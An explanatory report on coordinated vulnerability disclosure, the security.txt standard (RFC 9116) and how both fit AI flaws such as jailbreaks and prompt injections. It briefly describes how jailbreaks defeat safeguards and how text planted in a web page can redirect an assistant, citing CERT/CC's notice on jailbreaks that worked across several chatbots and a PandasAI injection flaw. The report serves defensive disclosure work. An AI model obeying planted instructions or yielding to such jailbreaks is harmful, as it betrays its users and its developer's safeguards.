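# Security policy files and legal safe harbours for reporting flaws in AI systems

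## How security flaws are reported, and what is different about AI

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a software maker, and eventually the public, about a security weakness in its software. In security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, by reading private information, altering what should stay unchanged, or stopping the system from working. Outsiders find many of these weaknesses, and over about thirty years the software industry has developed a routine for handling their reports, with set roles, customary deadlines and a public scheme for numbering vulnerabilities.

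This routine is also applied to AI systems, but it does not quite fit them. A chatbot runs on ordinary servers and code, and a bug in its login page is like any other software bug. But the language model behind it can also misbehave when the code has no errors. A person who notices this may not know whom to tell, whether they had permission to test, whether the company considers the behaviour a problem, or when they may discuss it publicly.

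### An ordinary bug, from discovery to public notice

Much of the vocabulary for reporting security flaws comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has acted as an intermediary between people who report flaws and software makers since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure).

In an invented example, a student who runs a small website notices that her photo-gallery program shows private albums to visitors who have not logged in. In the terms of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, she is the finder, and she becomes the reporter once she tells someone. The company that wrote the program is the vendor. Everyone who runs it on a website, including the student, is a deployer.

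If a researcher publishes a security flaw as soon as she finds it, attackers learn of it before deployers have a fix to install. If she tells no one, the flaw remains for someone malicious to find. The usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which she reports the flaw privately and publishes it after the affected parties have had time to act. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo.

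So she looks for the vendor's disclosure policy, a public statement of how to report flaws, what the vendor accepts and what it promises in return. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), common elements include a description of how the vendor receives reports, expected response times, an embargo and a jointly chosen publication date. A vendor without a policy can assemble one from the model clauses in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates*. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports.

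The vendor's staff then try to reproduce the problem, decide how urgent it is, and write and test a patch, which the student may check for them. Reproducing reported problems has become the bottleneck. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), for which more than 700 people registered, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings from AI bug-hunting tools. One speaker asked reporters to include only the detail needed to understand and reproduce the issue.

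If the vendor never answers, the student can ask CERT/CC to act as coordinator, which means checking the report, contacting the vendor and planning publication. CERT/CC may decline, for instance because the bug is minor or its staff are busy. If it accepts, it will publish the flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists, according to a June 2026 copy of its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC (2000) announced the same deadline to a security mailing list in October 2000. It argued that a shorter deadline would not help large organisations fix things faster, and that with no deadline, researchers tend to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC has the final say over its own notices, but the student can still publish the information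 herself whenever she likes.

Before publication, the bug needs an identifier, such as CVE-2023-29374, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers and write the matching records. The vendor normally decides first whether to assign one. If the bug is already public and the vendor declines, or does not respond within 72 hours, the programme can hand the decision to another authority. The identifier lets the student, the vendor and several thousand site owners be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CVE does not rank flaws by severity, as speakers at the July forum repeatedly pointed out.

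One or two weeks before the agreed date, CERT/CC shows its draft notice to the vendor and the student who reported the flaw. On the day, all three may publish their own advisories describing the problem and saying where to get the patch, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds an entry. Private albums stay exposed until deployers install the patch, and anyone who reads the advisories can now learn where the flaw is.

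### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

With AI systems, the vendor's role falls to the developer, the organisation that makes or controls the system. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and often add filters around them. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to produce what those safeguards are meant to block. A harmless example is a customer getting a shop's AI assistant to write an obscene limerick when its developer has forbidden it to swear.

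A universal jailbreak works consistently across a wide range of harmful requests, so a single one defeats a whole set of safeguards. In the shop example, the same input would also produce horoscopes, betting tips and anything else the developer had set the system to refuse.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Text placed in material that the model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions instead of the user's. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, and the summary ends with praise for a brand of kettle because the page's author planted an instruction there.

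Some of these problems clearly fit the old categories of vulnerability. In February 2025 CERT/CC published a note on a flaw in PandasAI, a tool for querying data in plain language, that could let an outsider run arbitrary code through prompt injection. The limerick is harder to classify because nobody's data leaked, nothing changed that should have stayed fixed, and the service kept running.

The CVE rules can support either answer. Their definition of a vulnerability also includes behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A ban on swearing might count as such a policy, or it might only be house style. Another rule advises against treating the evasion of a detector as a vulnerability unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern, and a developer could plausibly cite this rule against many jailbreaks. But the numbering authorities are not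 allowed to reject a case solely because it involves AI. People inside the programme have found it hard to decide when AI issues should receive identifiers, and the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on the question. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, its AI working group later drafted a playbook and stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

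### The same route for a jailbreak

In early 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported to CERT/CC a jailbreak that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. Kuzsmar's affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and Liddle's affected seven. CERT/CC handled the jailbreaks as it would handle software bugs, then published a public notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

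CERT/CC notified five of the developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, which gave the first five 50 days' warning and X only 17. By then one developer, DeepSeek, had sent a statement for publication. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the two jailbreaks, although its description of the problem names DeepSeek under both. It listed the status of the other six developers as "unknown". Where a software notice would point to a patch, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had altered their services. The notice has no version numbers or CVE identifier, and outsiders cannot tell from it which developer changed what, or when.

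CERT/CC's routine for handling reports depends on four conditions that are so common in software that they are rarely stated: the bug happens every time, the program has a version number, a patch removes the fault, and the vendor who receives the report can write that patch. Each of these conditions is doubtful for a jailbreak.

Flaws in a language model are harder to reproduce because the model picks its words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Another model graded every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one grade. Even at temperature zero, where output should hardly vary, 5 to 12 per cent did, partly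 because of hardware and partly because the grading was inconsistent. For one of the models, a single try matched the verdict from all 20 only 92.5 per cent of the time.

These were plain requests, not jailbreaks, and the models were much smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. Requests for copyrighted text were also by far the least stable category, so the percentages should not be applied to a real report. Even so, "it worked" and "we tried it and it refused" are both weak claims about a model, and a useful report gives the number of attempts and successes. Deciding what counts as a finding is also difficult, because everyone expects a statistical system to make occasional mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter, where one missed message matters little but an easy, repeatable way past the filter deserves a report.

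A version number may also not identify exactly what a reporter tested, because most people reach a model through the developer's servers, and the developer can change what runs there without telling them. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as any undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. This includes changes to a safety filter, or to the rule that routes questions between models, even if the models themselves stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 hosted access points from ten providers every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities that the models assigned to their next word. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the access points. When asked about them, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. The changes remain unconfirmed, and nearly all involved models with publicly downloadable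 weights, which might be expected to change less. The method would also probably miss a new filter added outside the model, which is the sort of change that stops a jailbreak.

A finder may report a flaw on Monday, but when the developer's staff try her input on Thursday, the flaw does not appear. The model's output may have varied by chance, someone may have already fixed the flaw, or an unrelated update may have affected the result. Cattell and colleagues observe that once a hosted model has been fixed, nobody outside the developer can reproduce the original flaw. The finder then has little evidence if the developer disputes that the flaw existed or that she was the first to report it.

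The gallery company can stop strangers seeing the albums by correcting its access check, but a model has no equivalent line of code to correct. According to Cattell and colleagues, the remedy may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for, and models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. A new filter is quicker, but it may only make the jailbreak work less often, and it may block some innocent requests. The 45-day custom assumes that somebody can tell when the fix is done and the embargo is over, which is unclear for a model. Hosting has one advantage, which is that the developer is also the deployer, so a remedy reaches every user at once without being installed. That advantage disappears when anyone may download the model's files, because the old copies stay in circulation.

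Finally, the same flaw may affect systems from more than one company. When a flaw is in a shared code library, a coordinator passes the original author's patch to everyone downstream. The eight chatbots of April 2025 came from several makers, and there was no single patch to pass along. In Carnegie Mellon University's July 2026 news item *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute said that someone who spots a problem in one system is not checking whether other vendors share it. Reports therefore often go to a single vendor, and getting them to all the others is a separate problem. But CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely with every party added to an embargo and every week it lasts.

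### What a finder needs

The student could report the gallery bug with just a contact form and some patience, but someone who wants to test the safeguards of a hosted model needs more than that before starting.

Someone reporting a flaw first needs a contact address where a person able to understand the report will read it. CERT/CC concedes that first contact with a vendor can be harder than it should be. At an AI company, the security team and the people responsible for model behaviour may each assume that a jailbreak is the other's responsibility. Some websites have a security.txt, a small text file at a fixed location with instructions for reporting security problems.

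The finder also needs permission. The student could install the gallery on her own laptop and attack that copy, but a hosted model exists only on the developer's machines, under the developer's terms. Testing its safeguards means asking it for things those terms may forbid. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. Researchers who do it can still lose their accounts or receive a letter from a lawyer. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that meets stated conditions, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or restrict the researcher's accounts.

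Permission is of little use to a finder who doesn't know its scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw that a disclosure policy or bounty covers. As DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC shows, a finder can do everything properly and then learn that the developer classifies the result differently than she expected.

Finally, both sides must agree on a rule for publication before any dispute arises. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to CERT/CC, the 45-day default applies. If the researcher deals only with the developer, the terms are whatever the two agree on, and may include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the researcher to reveal the findings. CERT/CC advises researchers to find out whether an NDA might apply, and what its legal consequences would be, before they send anything.

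## How a security.txt file works

In April 2024 the maintainer of libexpat, a code library built into many hardware products, tried to write to the companies using it about a security issue. He never found the right contact for some of them, as he recounts in *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025). An old convention is to write to "security@" followed by the company's domain name, but this provides only a single email address and no information about how the company handles reports.

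*RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) defines the security.txt file to fill this gap. RFCs are numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the technical specifications that much of the internet runs on. RFC 9116 is classed as "informational", so it is not formally an internet standard, but the IETF community reviewed it and agreed to publish it.

### A valid file, line by line

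Suppose that the company behind the student's photo-gallery program has the website gallery.example. It would put its file at gallery.example/.well-known/security.txt. The .well-known folder is a reserved place where programs can look for information about a site without knowing how the site is laid out. A company may also keep a copy at the top level of the site, but if both exist, finders must use the one under .well-known. The server has to deliver the file as plain text over an encrypted (https) connection. The file could look like this:

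```
# Reports about gallery.example and the gallery program
Contact: mailto:security@gallery.example
Contact: https://gallery.example/report
Expires: 2027-06-30T12:00:00Z
Encryption: https://gallery.example/pgp-key.txt
Policy: https://gallery.example/disclosure-policy
Preferred-Languages: en, de
Canonical: https://gallery.example/.well-known/security.txt
Bug-Bounty: False
```

The first line starts with #, which makes it a comment for human readers. Each of the remaining lines has a field name, a colon and a value.

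The two **Contact** lines in the student's example are an email address and a web form. The file must have at least one Contact line. A company can include any number of them, including phone numbers, and lists them in order of preference, so the student should try the email address first. Each value must be written as a link, which is why "mailto:" precedes the address.

**Expires** is the only other compulsory field, and it may appear only once. The student should stop relying on the file after noon UTC on 30 June 2027. Foudil and Shafranovich recommend a date less than a year ahead. Their example ends the date with a lowercase z, but in December 2022 a reader told the RFC Editor that it must be uppercase. The RFC Editor lists that correction as reported but not verified, so an uppercase Z is safer.

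**Encryption** links to a key for encrypting the student's report so that only the company can read it. The key must not appear in the file, and she must check that it belongs to the company. **Policy** links to the disclosure policy. **Preferred-Languages** means that she may write in English or German, with no preference between them. Without that line, she could assume that she should write in English.

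**Canonical** gives the address where the file belongs. If the student had found this text at an address not listed in the Canonical lines, she should not have trusted it. **Bug-Bounty** is a newer field, and "False" means the company pays no rewards. The specification also has optional fields for a page thanking earlier reporters (**Acknowledgments**) and security job openings (**Hiring**).

A security.txt file can rely on comments to explain what its contacts are for. A May 2025 copy of the file from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has three Contact lines. Only the comments between them explain that two are for coordinated disclosure and one is for incidents affecting the BSI itself. A program that follows the specification would read all three as one list in order of preference and mistake the incident address for a third choice for disclosure.

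### Which site the file covers

The example file covers only gallery.example. It does not cover subdomains such as shop.gallery.example, and a file on a subdomain would not cover the main site. An organisation with many subdomains therefore needs a separate file for each. Researchers do not always apply this rule strictly. *RFC 9116 („security.txt“) an deutschen Hochschulservern*, a study of German universities by Eckstein, Rosenauer and colleagues, counted three universities as covered because their sites were subdomains of a state government's site that had the file.

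A file may also apply to the products and services of the organisation that publishes it. The student needs this provision because she found her bug in a copy of the program running on her own website. Foudil and Shafranovich leave the details of scope to the disclosure policy. They intend the file for reporting vulnerabilities in products, and they advise against using it to report that someone has already broken into a website, since the intruder may have altered the file.

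A digital signature offers some protection against such tampering. The company signs the text with a private key, using a widely used standard called OpenPGP, and puts the signature in the same file. The student's software checks the signature against the company's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the text. If the signed text includes a Canonical line, the signature also covers the file's location, so an attacker cannot pass off a copy on another site as that site's own file.

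The student still needs another source to confirm that the public key is the company's. She also can't assume that the key under Encryption was used to make the signature. HTTP Archive, a project that measures how websites are built, found signatures on only 2 per cent of security.txt files in its 2025 Web Almanac.

### Adding new fields

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the official lists of names and numbers for internet protocols, also keeps the list of fields for security.txt. Anyone who wants to add a field must submit its name, a short description and a statement of whether it may appear more than once. Two designated experts, Foudil and Shafranovich, who also wrote the standard, then judge whether the field would be useful to organisations and researchers and whether it fits accepted disclosure practice.

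Every field added this way is optional, and finders' software must ignore any field it does not support. A new field therefore cannot break old programs, but a company can't count on any finder's software to process the field, at least until its developers add support.

The original specification had eight fields, and IANA has since registered two more. OASIS, a standards organisation, announced the first, CSAF, in February 2023. It links to a company's security advisories in the machine-readable Common Security Advisory Framework format. HTTP Archive's figure for the CSAF field's use in 2025 rounds to zero per cent. The second field, Bug-Bounty, followed in March 2026. The maintainers of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, set it to "False" to deter "beg bounties", or unsolicited requests for payment, according to Fedora's *Update security.txt for end date and add some more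 fields*.

Before that field existed, organisations had to improvise. A June 2026 copy of the file for AusweisApp, the German government's identity app, has two lines beginning "Note:", one of which says there is no bounty. The grammar permits unregistered field names, but programs that follow the specification ignore both lines. The Dutch Museum Hogewoerd used comments instead. In a copy from the same month, it warns that it will ignore automated reports and generic reports written by a language model. Automated scanners skip comments, so the senders the museum most wants to deter are the least likely to see the warning.

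IANA's *security.txt Fields* (2021), last updated on 7 March 2026, lists ten fields. None of them concerns AI, so an AI developer has the same registered fields available as any other organisation.

### The specification's warnings

Foudil and Shafranovich warn in the specification that having no file may be better than having an outdated one, because a report sent to an old address could reach a stranger, who would then learn of an unfixed flaw. The Expires field only helps if organisations choose sensible dates, and the BSI's file, for example, was set to expire in June 2099.

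A security.txt file can become inaccurate before it expires, even if its expiry date is sensible. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, moved their security reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub at the end of January 2026. Project lead Daniel Stenberg called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and reports returned to HackerOne on 1 March. Any contact file written for the project in February with an expiry date eleven months away would have been wrong within weeks, but would still have looked current.

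Someone who takes over a website can change the contact address in its security.txt file to collect reports meant for the owner, or redirect visitors to a file on another site. Organisations should sign the file and check it regularly for changes. Finders should note any redirects and compare the file with older copies if they can. On sites where users choose their own page names, an ordinary user might claim the name "security.txt", so the operator should reserve it.

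A hostile site can also attack the finder's software with a very large or malformed file. Foudil and Shafranovich suggest that programs may refuse files larger than 32 kilobytes, files with more than 1,000 lines and fields longer than 2,048 characters. The organisation faces a similar risk, because the reports it receives may be malicious.

Spam is harder to prevent. An address published in a fixed place is easy to collect, and people can send it automated scan results they haven't read. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) concedes in its publication *security.txt* that unwanted messages will come and that web forms and captchas do not stop them completely.

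Curl's experience suggests that the burden of handling reports may be changing. Stenberg has said that the project received worthless AI-written reports before it ended its bounty, but that since about March 2026 it has received what he calls "high quality chaos". Curl was already famous and had paid for reports, so its experience is weak evidence of how much mail a security.txt file attracts by itself. But an organisation that publishes one should expect to spend time sorting what arrives, and some of the machine-written reports will now need to be read carefully.

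Section 5.5, "No Implied Permission for Testing", is the most important warning for testers. Foudil and Shafranovich say researchers should not assume that the presence or absence of a security.txt file grants or denies permission to test. A researcher might otherwise treat the file as an invitation to probe the site, and a company without one might claim that its absence meant testing was forbidden and retaliate against someone who reported a flaw. Any permission has to come from elsewhere, and they name the disclosure policy or a future field as possible sources.

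No registered field grants permission to test. Bug-Bounty comes closest, but it only concerns money. Any permission would have to come from the policy linked in the Policy field, which HTTP Archive found in just 37 per cent of the files on desktop sites and 34 per cent on mobile sites. Most files therefore tell the finder where to send a report but don't link to a document that might have allowed the testing. A reporting address alone is not enough for someone who wants to test a model on a developer's servers.

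### How many sites have the file, and how many get it right

Few websites have a security.txt file. HTTP Archive found one on 1.82 per cent of desktop sites and 1.72 per cent of mobile sites in 2025, up from 1 per cent in 2024. On 13 June 2026, Helme requested the home page of every site on a list of the million most popular. Of the 819,002 sites that responded, 9,927, or about 1.2 per cent, had a valid file (Helme, 2026, *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*).

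These two levels are easy to reconcile, because Helme counted only valid files and HTTP Archive estimated that at least a quarter of the files it found were invalid. The growth rates are harder to reconcile, because HTTP Archive's share nearly doubled in a year, while Helme's count rose only about 10 per cent in four years. Hosting companies may have been adding the file to many smaller sites at once, which could explain the difference. The Hiring field, which is an odd one for a small site to fill in, appears in 37 per cent of HTTP Archive's files, and this would fit with many sites sharing a template. Neither source tested this explanation.

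The evidence of hosting companies' influence is better in Switzerland. *The Swiss security.txt landscape* (daniiiol, 2026) found the file for 880 of 2,110 municipalities (42 per cent), and in most cases the firm running the website had supplied it. That share is high for small public bodies, and it probably reflects decisions by a few suppliers more than by hundreds of municipalities.

Large companies do much better than the average website. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) followed the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, the DAX, from 2023. In the later survey, 27 had both a security.txt file and a disclosure programme, and only three had neither. Seven companies that had neither in 2023 had since published the file without a programme, so someone who found a flaw could reach them but had no published terms to rely on. Not all hardware makers follow this pattern. In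 2025, the libexpat maintainer checked 50 companies that used his library and found that 39 had no file.

Creating a security.txt file takes a few minutes, so Eckstein and colleagues tested whether emailing universities would prompt them to publish one. In March 2023, only 20 of 420 German universities had a file. The team emailed about 320 of the others and kept about 80 as a control group. Some emails included instructions, some mentioned a neighbouring university that already had the file, and some did both. After 100 days, 21 more universities had published a file, none of them in the control group. The emails clearly had an effect, though a small one, and too few universities responded to show whether the wording mattered. The team then sent a second email, this time including the control group, and by March 2024, 59 universities (14 per cent) had a file.

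The team received no reply to 87 per cent of its first emails. It had taken the addresses from the legal notices on the universities' websites, and it suspects that some messages never reached anyone responsible for security. Someone reporting a real vulnerability might also have received no reply, although recipients may have thought these emails unimportant because they were labelled as part of a student project.

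Many security.txt files contain errors. HTTP Archive found a Contact line in about 95 per cent of files and an Expires line in 75 per cent, up from about half in 2024. URIports' *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes*, an earlier scan of the top million domains, found 6,816 files. Only 19 per cent of them met the specification, and 18 per cent had passed their expiry date.

URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) found that 10 per cent of files used the British spelling "Acknowledgements", which programs will not recognise, though this does little harm. In 26 per cent of cases, however, the Canonical address did not match the file's location, so a finder who followed the specification would have to distrust a file that was probably genuine. URIports sells a service that monitors such files, which gives it a commercial interest in finding faults, but its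 checks are mechanical and anyone can repeat them.

### Governments that require or recommend it

The Netherlands requires its public sector to use the file. On 25 May 2023 the Dutch standards body put it on its "comply or explain" list, which binds municipalities, provinces, water boards and central government, according to the Netherlands Standardisation Forum's *security.txt mandatory for Dutch government* (2023). Forum Standaardisatie's *Forumadvies security.txt* (2023) proposed applying the rule to every system that the public can reach over the web. Nearly 20 per cent of the government websites measured early that year already had the file.

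In a note published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official publications service, the government acknowledges that public bodies do not always meet their obligation to comply with the standards on the list. The Digital Trust Center, a Dutch government body that supports businesses, uses security.txt files to find out whom to warn when a company faces a serious cyber threat.

In the United States, Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in 2020 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires civilian federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy, rather than a security.txt file. The format's own website, *security.txt*, lists CISA among the file's endorsers, along with the French and Italian governments and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) encourages companies and public administrations to adopt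 the file (*Security.txt*, May 2026 version). The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends it in Germany, where it found the file on 1.8 per cent of websites (FAME Systems, *Only 1.8 Percent*, 2026).

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, also applies to private companies. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents to the authorities, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Act requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports, but they do not have to publish that address in a security.txt file. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) therefore overstates the Act when it claims in *security.txt* that the file itself will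 become mandatory.

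## Adapting the file to AI systems

AI developers can already use security.txt to collect reports of jailbreaks, as xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, has done. In a February 2026 copy of its file, xAI asks people to email safety@x.ai about "prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc" and to report product bugs through HackerOne or to vulnerabilities@x.ai. A person reading the file can quickly find the right address, but software that follows the specification will miss safety@x.ai because xAI put it in a paragraph of prose.

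### What a program gets from xAI's file

Much of xAI's text breaks Foudil and Shafranovich's formal grammar, in which every line must be blank, a comment or a field, and a field name may not contain a space.

| Text in xAI's file | Under the grammar | What a program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "Contact: mailto:vulnerabilities@x.ai" | Valid field | The address, for reports of every kind |
| "Security Attestations:" and "Communication Policy:" | Invalid, because the names contain spaces | Nothing |
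| The heading ">Model Safety Issues" and the sentence with safety@x.ai | Neither a field nor a comment | Nothing |
| "Low: $250-$750 and Hall of Fame thanks" | Valid on a line of its own, as an unregistered field called "Low" | Nothing, unless someone has written software for that field |

A strict program would reject the whole file. A lenient one would skip the invalid lines and keep vulnerabilities@x.ai as the only contact, so it would send jailbreak reports to the product security team. It would also lose the HackerOne link and xAI's request not to write to security@x.ai, the address the company sends replies from. Because the file has no Policy line, the program could not follow a link to the missing details.

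xAI could make the file valid by putting # in front of the prose and hyphens in the two faulty names. That would not help with jailbreaks, since programs skip comments as well.

Even a human reader learns much less from xAI about jailbreaks than about product bugs. For product bugs, xAI lists what is out of scope, refuses reports whose only evidence is a video, and offers rewards of $250 to $20,000. For jailbreaks, it provides one sentence with an email address and doesn't say which jailbreaks count or whether testing is allowed. The file was due to expire on 7 June 2026, so xAI may have changed this since.

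### The files of other developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also publish the file, and Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) reproduces the one Microsoft used at the time. None of these five files lists a separate contact for jailbreaks or other model behaviour. These copies date from different times, and some of the companies will have edited their files since.

| Developer | Date of copy | Contacts | Policy links | Expires |
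|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 2026 | One email address, plus others in prose | None | 7 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | Bugcrowd page, email | One | Missing |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | HackerOne form | One | 31 December 2026 |
| Google | June 2026, from its Spanish site | Web page, email | One | 1 April 2030 |
| Meta | Probably October 2024 | Web form | Two | 6 November 2024, in the wrong date format |
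| Microsoft | November 2024 | Web form, email | Three | 10 October 2025 |

OpenAI signed its file, which few organisations do, but left out the compulsory Expires line. In February 2026, another of its servers still had an older file that had expired two years earlier. A strict program would reject both files, but both contain the same email address, disclosure@openai.com, so a person could probably use either to report a flaw.

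Some developers have a separate route for reporting model flaws but don't mention it in security.txt. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, but Anthropic's security.txt leads finders to the HackerOne form instead.

OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty and a separate security bounty, both on Bugcrowd. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, one team sorts the reports for both and may move a report from one programme to the other. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's disclosure page describes its bug bounty and encrypted incident reports but gives no route for reporting model safety flaws. Moving reports internally is arguably easier for finders than having a second address, because they do not have to guess how the company will classify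 a flaw.

The Policy lines are also harder for software to use than they look. One of Meta's two links leads to its bounty policy, and the other explains what Meta does when its own staff find a bug in another company's product. Only the comments above the lines show which is which, so a program could easily pick the wrong rules. One of Microsoft's three Policy lines links to its legal safe harbour, and it too is identified only by a comment. Meta's bounty policy is useful to AI testers because Meta lists Meta AI among the technologies in scope.

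Mistral AI links to its vulnerability disclosure programme from its contact page, alongside the links for press and privacy requests. People browsing the site can find the link there, but software that checks the .well-known folder for contacts won't find it.

### A file for an invented developer

Suppose that a company called Lantern runs a chat assistant at lantern.example and also publishes a smaller model that anyone may download. It could write the following file using only registered fields:

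```
# One team sorts all reports, so this form is always right
Contact: https://lantern.example/report
# Email for jailbreaks and prompt injections
Contact: mailto:model-safety@lantern.example
# Email for bugs in our websites and apps
Contact: mailto:security@lantern.example
Expires: 2027-06-30T12:00:00Z
Policy: https://lantern.example/disclosure-policy
Preferred-Languages: en
Canonical: https://lantern.example/.well-known/security.txt
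Bug-Bounty: True
```

Programs usually use the first Contact line, so Lantern lists a form there that accepts both security and model-safety reports. If it listed either team's address first, that team would also receive the other's reports, such as login bugs sent to model safety or jailbreaks sent to security. People can read the comments and choose a more specific address.

This version already gives finders most of what they need, provided the linked disclosure policy is good and covers model behaviour as well as software.

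Lantern adds four fields in a second version of the file. These fields are illustrative and not part of any standard, and the IANA list contains none of them.

```
# Unregistered fields, for illustration only
Model-Safety-Contact: https://lantern.example/report-model-flaw
Scope: https://lantern.example/scope.json
Safe-Harbor-Terms: https://lantern.example/disclosure-policy#safe-harbor
Report-Format: https://lantern.example/report-template.json
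```

Lantern risks little by adding them, but their value depends on what information each provides beyond the Policy link.

The case for **Model-Safety-Contact** is the strongest. It identifies the address for jailbreak reports in a form software can read, which no registered field can do, and xAI and Anthropic both have separate reporting routes that it could describe. But Lantern would have to define "model safety", because otherwise two companies could use the field and expect different reports. xAI classes prompt injection as a model-safety issue, but the prompt injection in PandasAI let an outsider run code, which a security team would want to know about.

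**Scope** is useful only if it links to something a program can read, rather than another web page for people. Lantern's link leads to a data file listing its products and the kinds of flaw it accepts for each. A testing program could therefore check before it starts that the assistant is in scope and that rude language, for example, is not. The difficulty is keeping the list consistent with the policy. Lantern would need to update the list whenever it renamed or replaced a model, and state which document prevails if the two conflict.

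With the **Safe-Harbor-Terms** field, a program can identify which of several links contains the legal promise. Microsoft's file gave that information only in comments meant for people. Software could then save a dated copy of the terms before each test, which may help a researcher if Lantern later changes them. The field is useful for a company with several policy pages, but for a company with only one policy, it mostly saves readers from scrolling to find the terms.

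**Report-Format** would let a reporting tool fill in the right form and check it for gaps before sending, which it could not do as reliably from a link to written instructions. The format could be Lantern's own or a shared one such as FLARE-AI, a structured form for reporting AI flaws. The field helps only if Lantern's staff have software that accepts the completed form. If they read the reports by hand, a good web form works just as well.

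So only the first field adds something the file clearly lacks. The others depend on data and software outside the file, and Lantern could link to that data from its disclosure policy without changing security.txt.

### When the flaw and the file belong to different companies

A security.txt file belongs to a website, but a model may run on many websites. Suppose a student uses Lantern's downloadable model through a hosting company and finds a jailbreak. If she looks up the host's security.txt, she will reach the host's security team, which did not train the model.

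For example, Together AI hosts models of this kind, and its file lists the company's own HackerOne page as the contact. The file's Policy line leads to a privacy page, so a finder could confirm that the line exists and still have no disclosure policy to read.

The host and Lantern both have some reason to want the student's report. The host could protect its own customers by adding a filter or no longer offering the model. Lantern could train the next version differently and warn other hosts, though it could not alter copies people had already downloaded. The file has no registered field for telling the student to write to both companies. Lantern could put its reporting address in the documentation it distributes with the model, where someone who has only the downloaded files would see it.

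A similar problem arises when a company builds an application on a rented model. The shop whose assistant wrote the obscene limerick may have written the assistant's instructions but sent every question to Lantern's servers. Customers see only the shop's name, and its security.txt lists only its own contacts. The shop can change its instructions, but if the same input triggers the same flaw in every application that uses the model, Lantern needs the report more than the shop does.

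Permission is harder to settle than the contact. The shop can promise not to sue a tester, but it cannot promise this for Lantern, whose terms may forbid the same test. Existing programmes have the same problem. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts some reports involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to SecurityBrief, this testing must comply with the terms of the third parties involved. A researcher could have OpenAI's permission and still break the rules of the company that runs the tool.

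A Scope field could at least state which layer each company is responsible for. The shop's entry might cover the assistant's instructions and its access to customer orders, and refer anyone who finds a flaw in the model to Lantern. But that only works if the shop is willing to reveal whose model it uses.

### Why "safe harbour: true" can mislead

Legal protection usually depends on who the researcher is and what they did, so a single line reading "Safe-Harbor: true" would usually leave out necessary conditions. Software could read such a line easily, and the Bug-Bounty field already takes a true-or-false value, but that field only states whether a company pays rewards, which is the same for everyone.

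Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes researchers who are on a sanctions list or live in a country under US sanctions. It also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws and bars them from using social engineering, such as phishing, against Anthropic's staff. If a researcher in London and another in Tehran ran the same test and sent identical reports, only the first would meet these conditions, but a true-or-false field would show both the same value.

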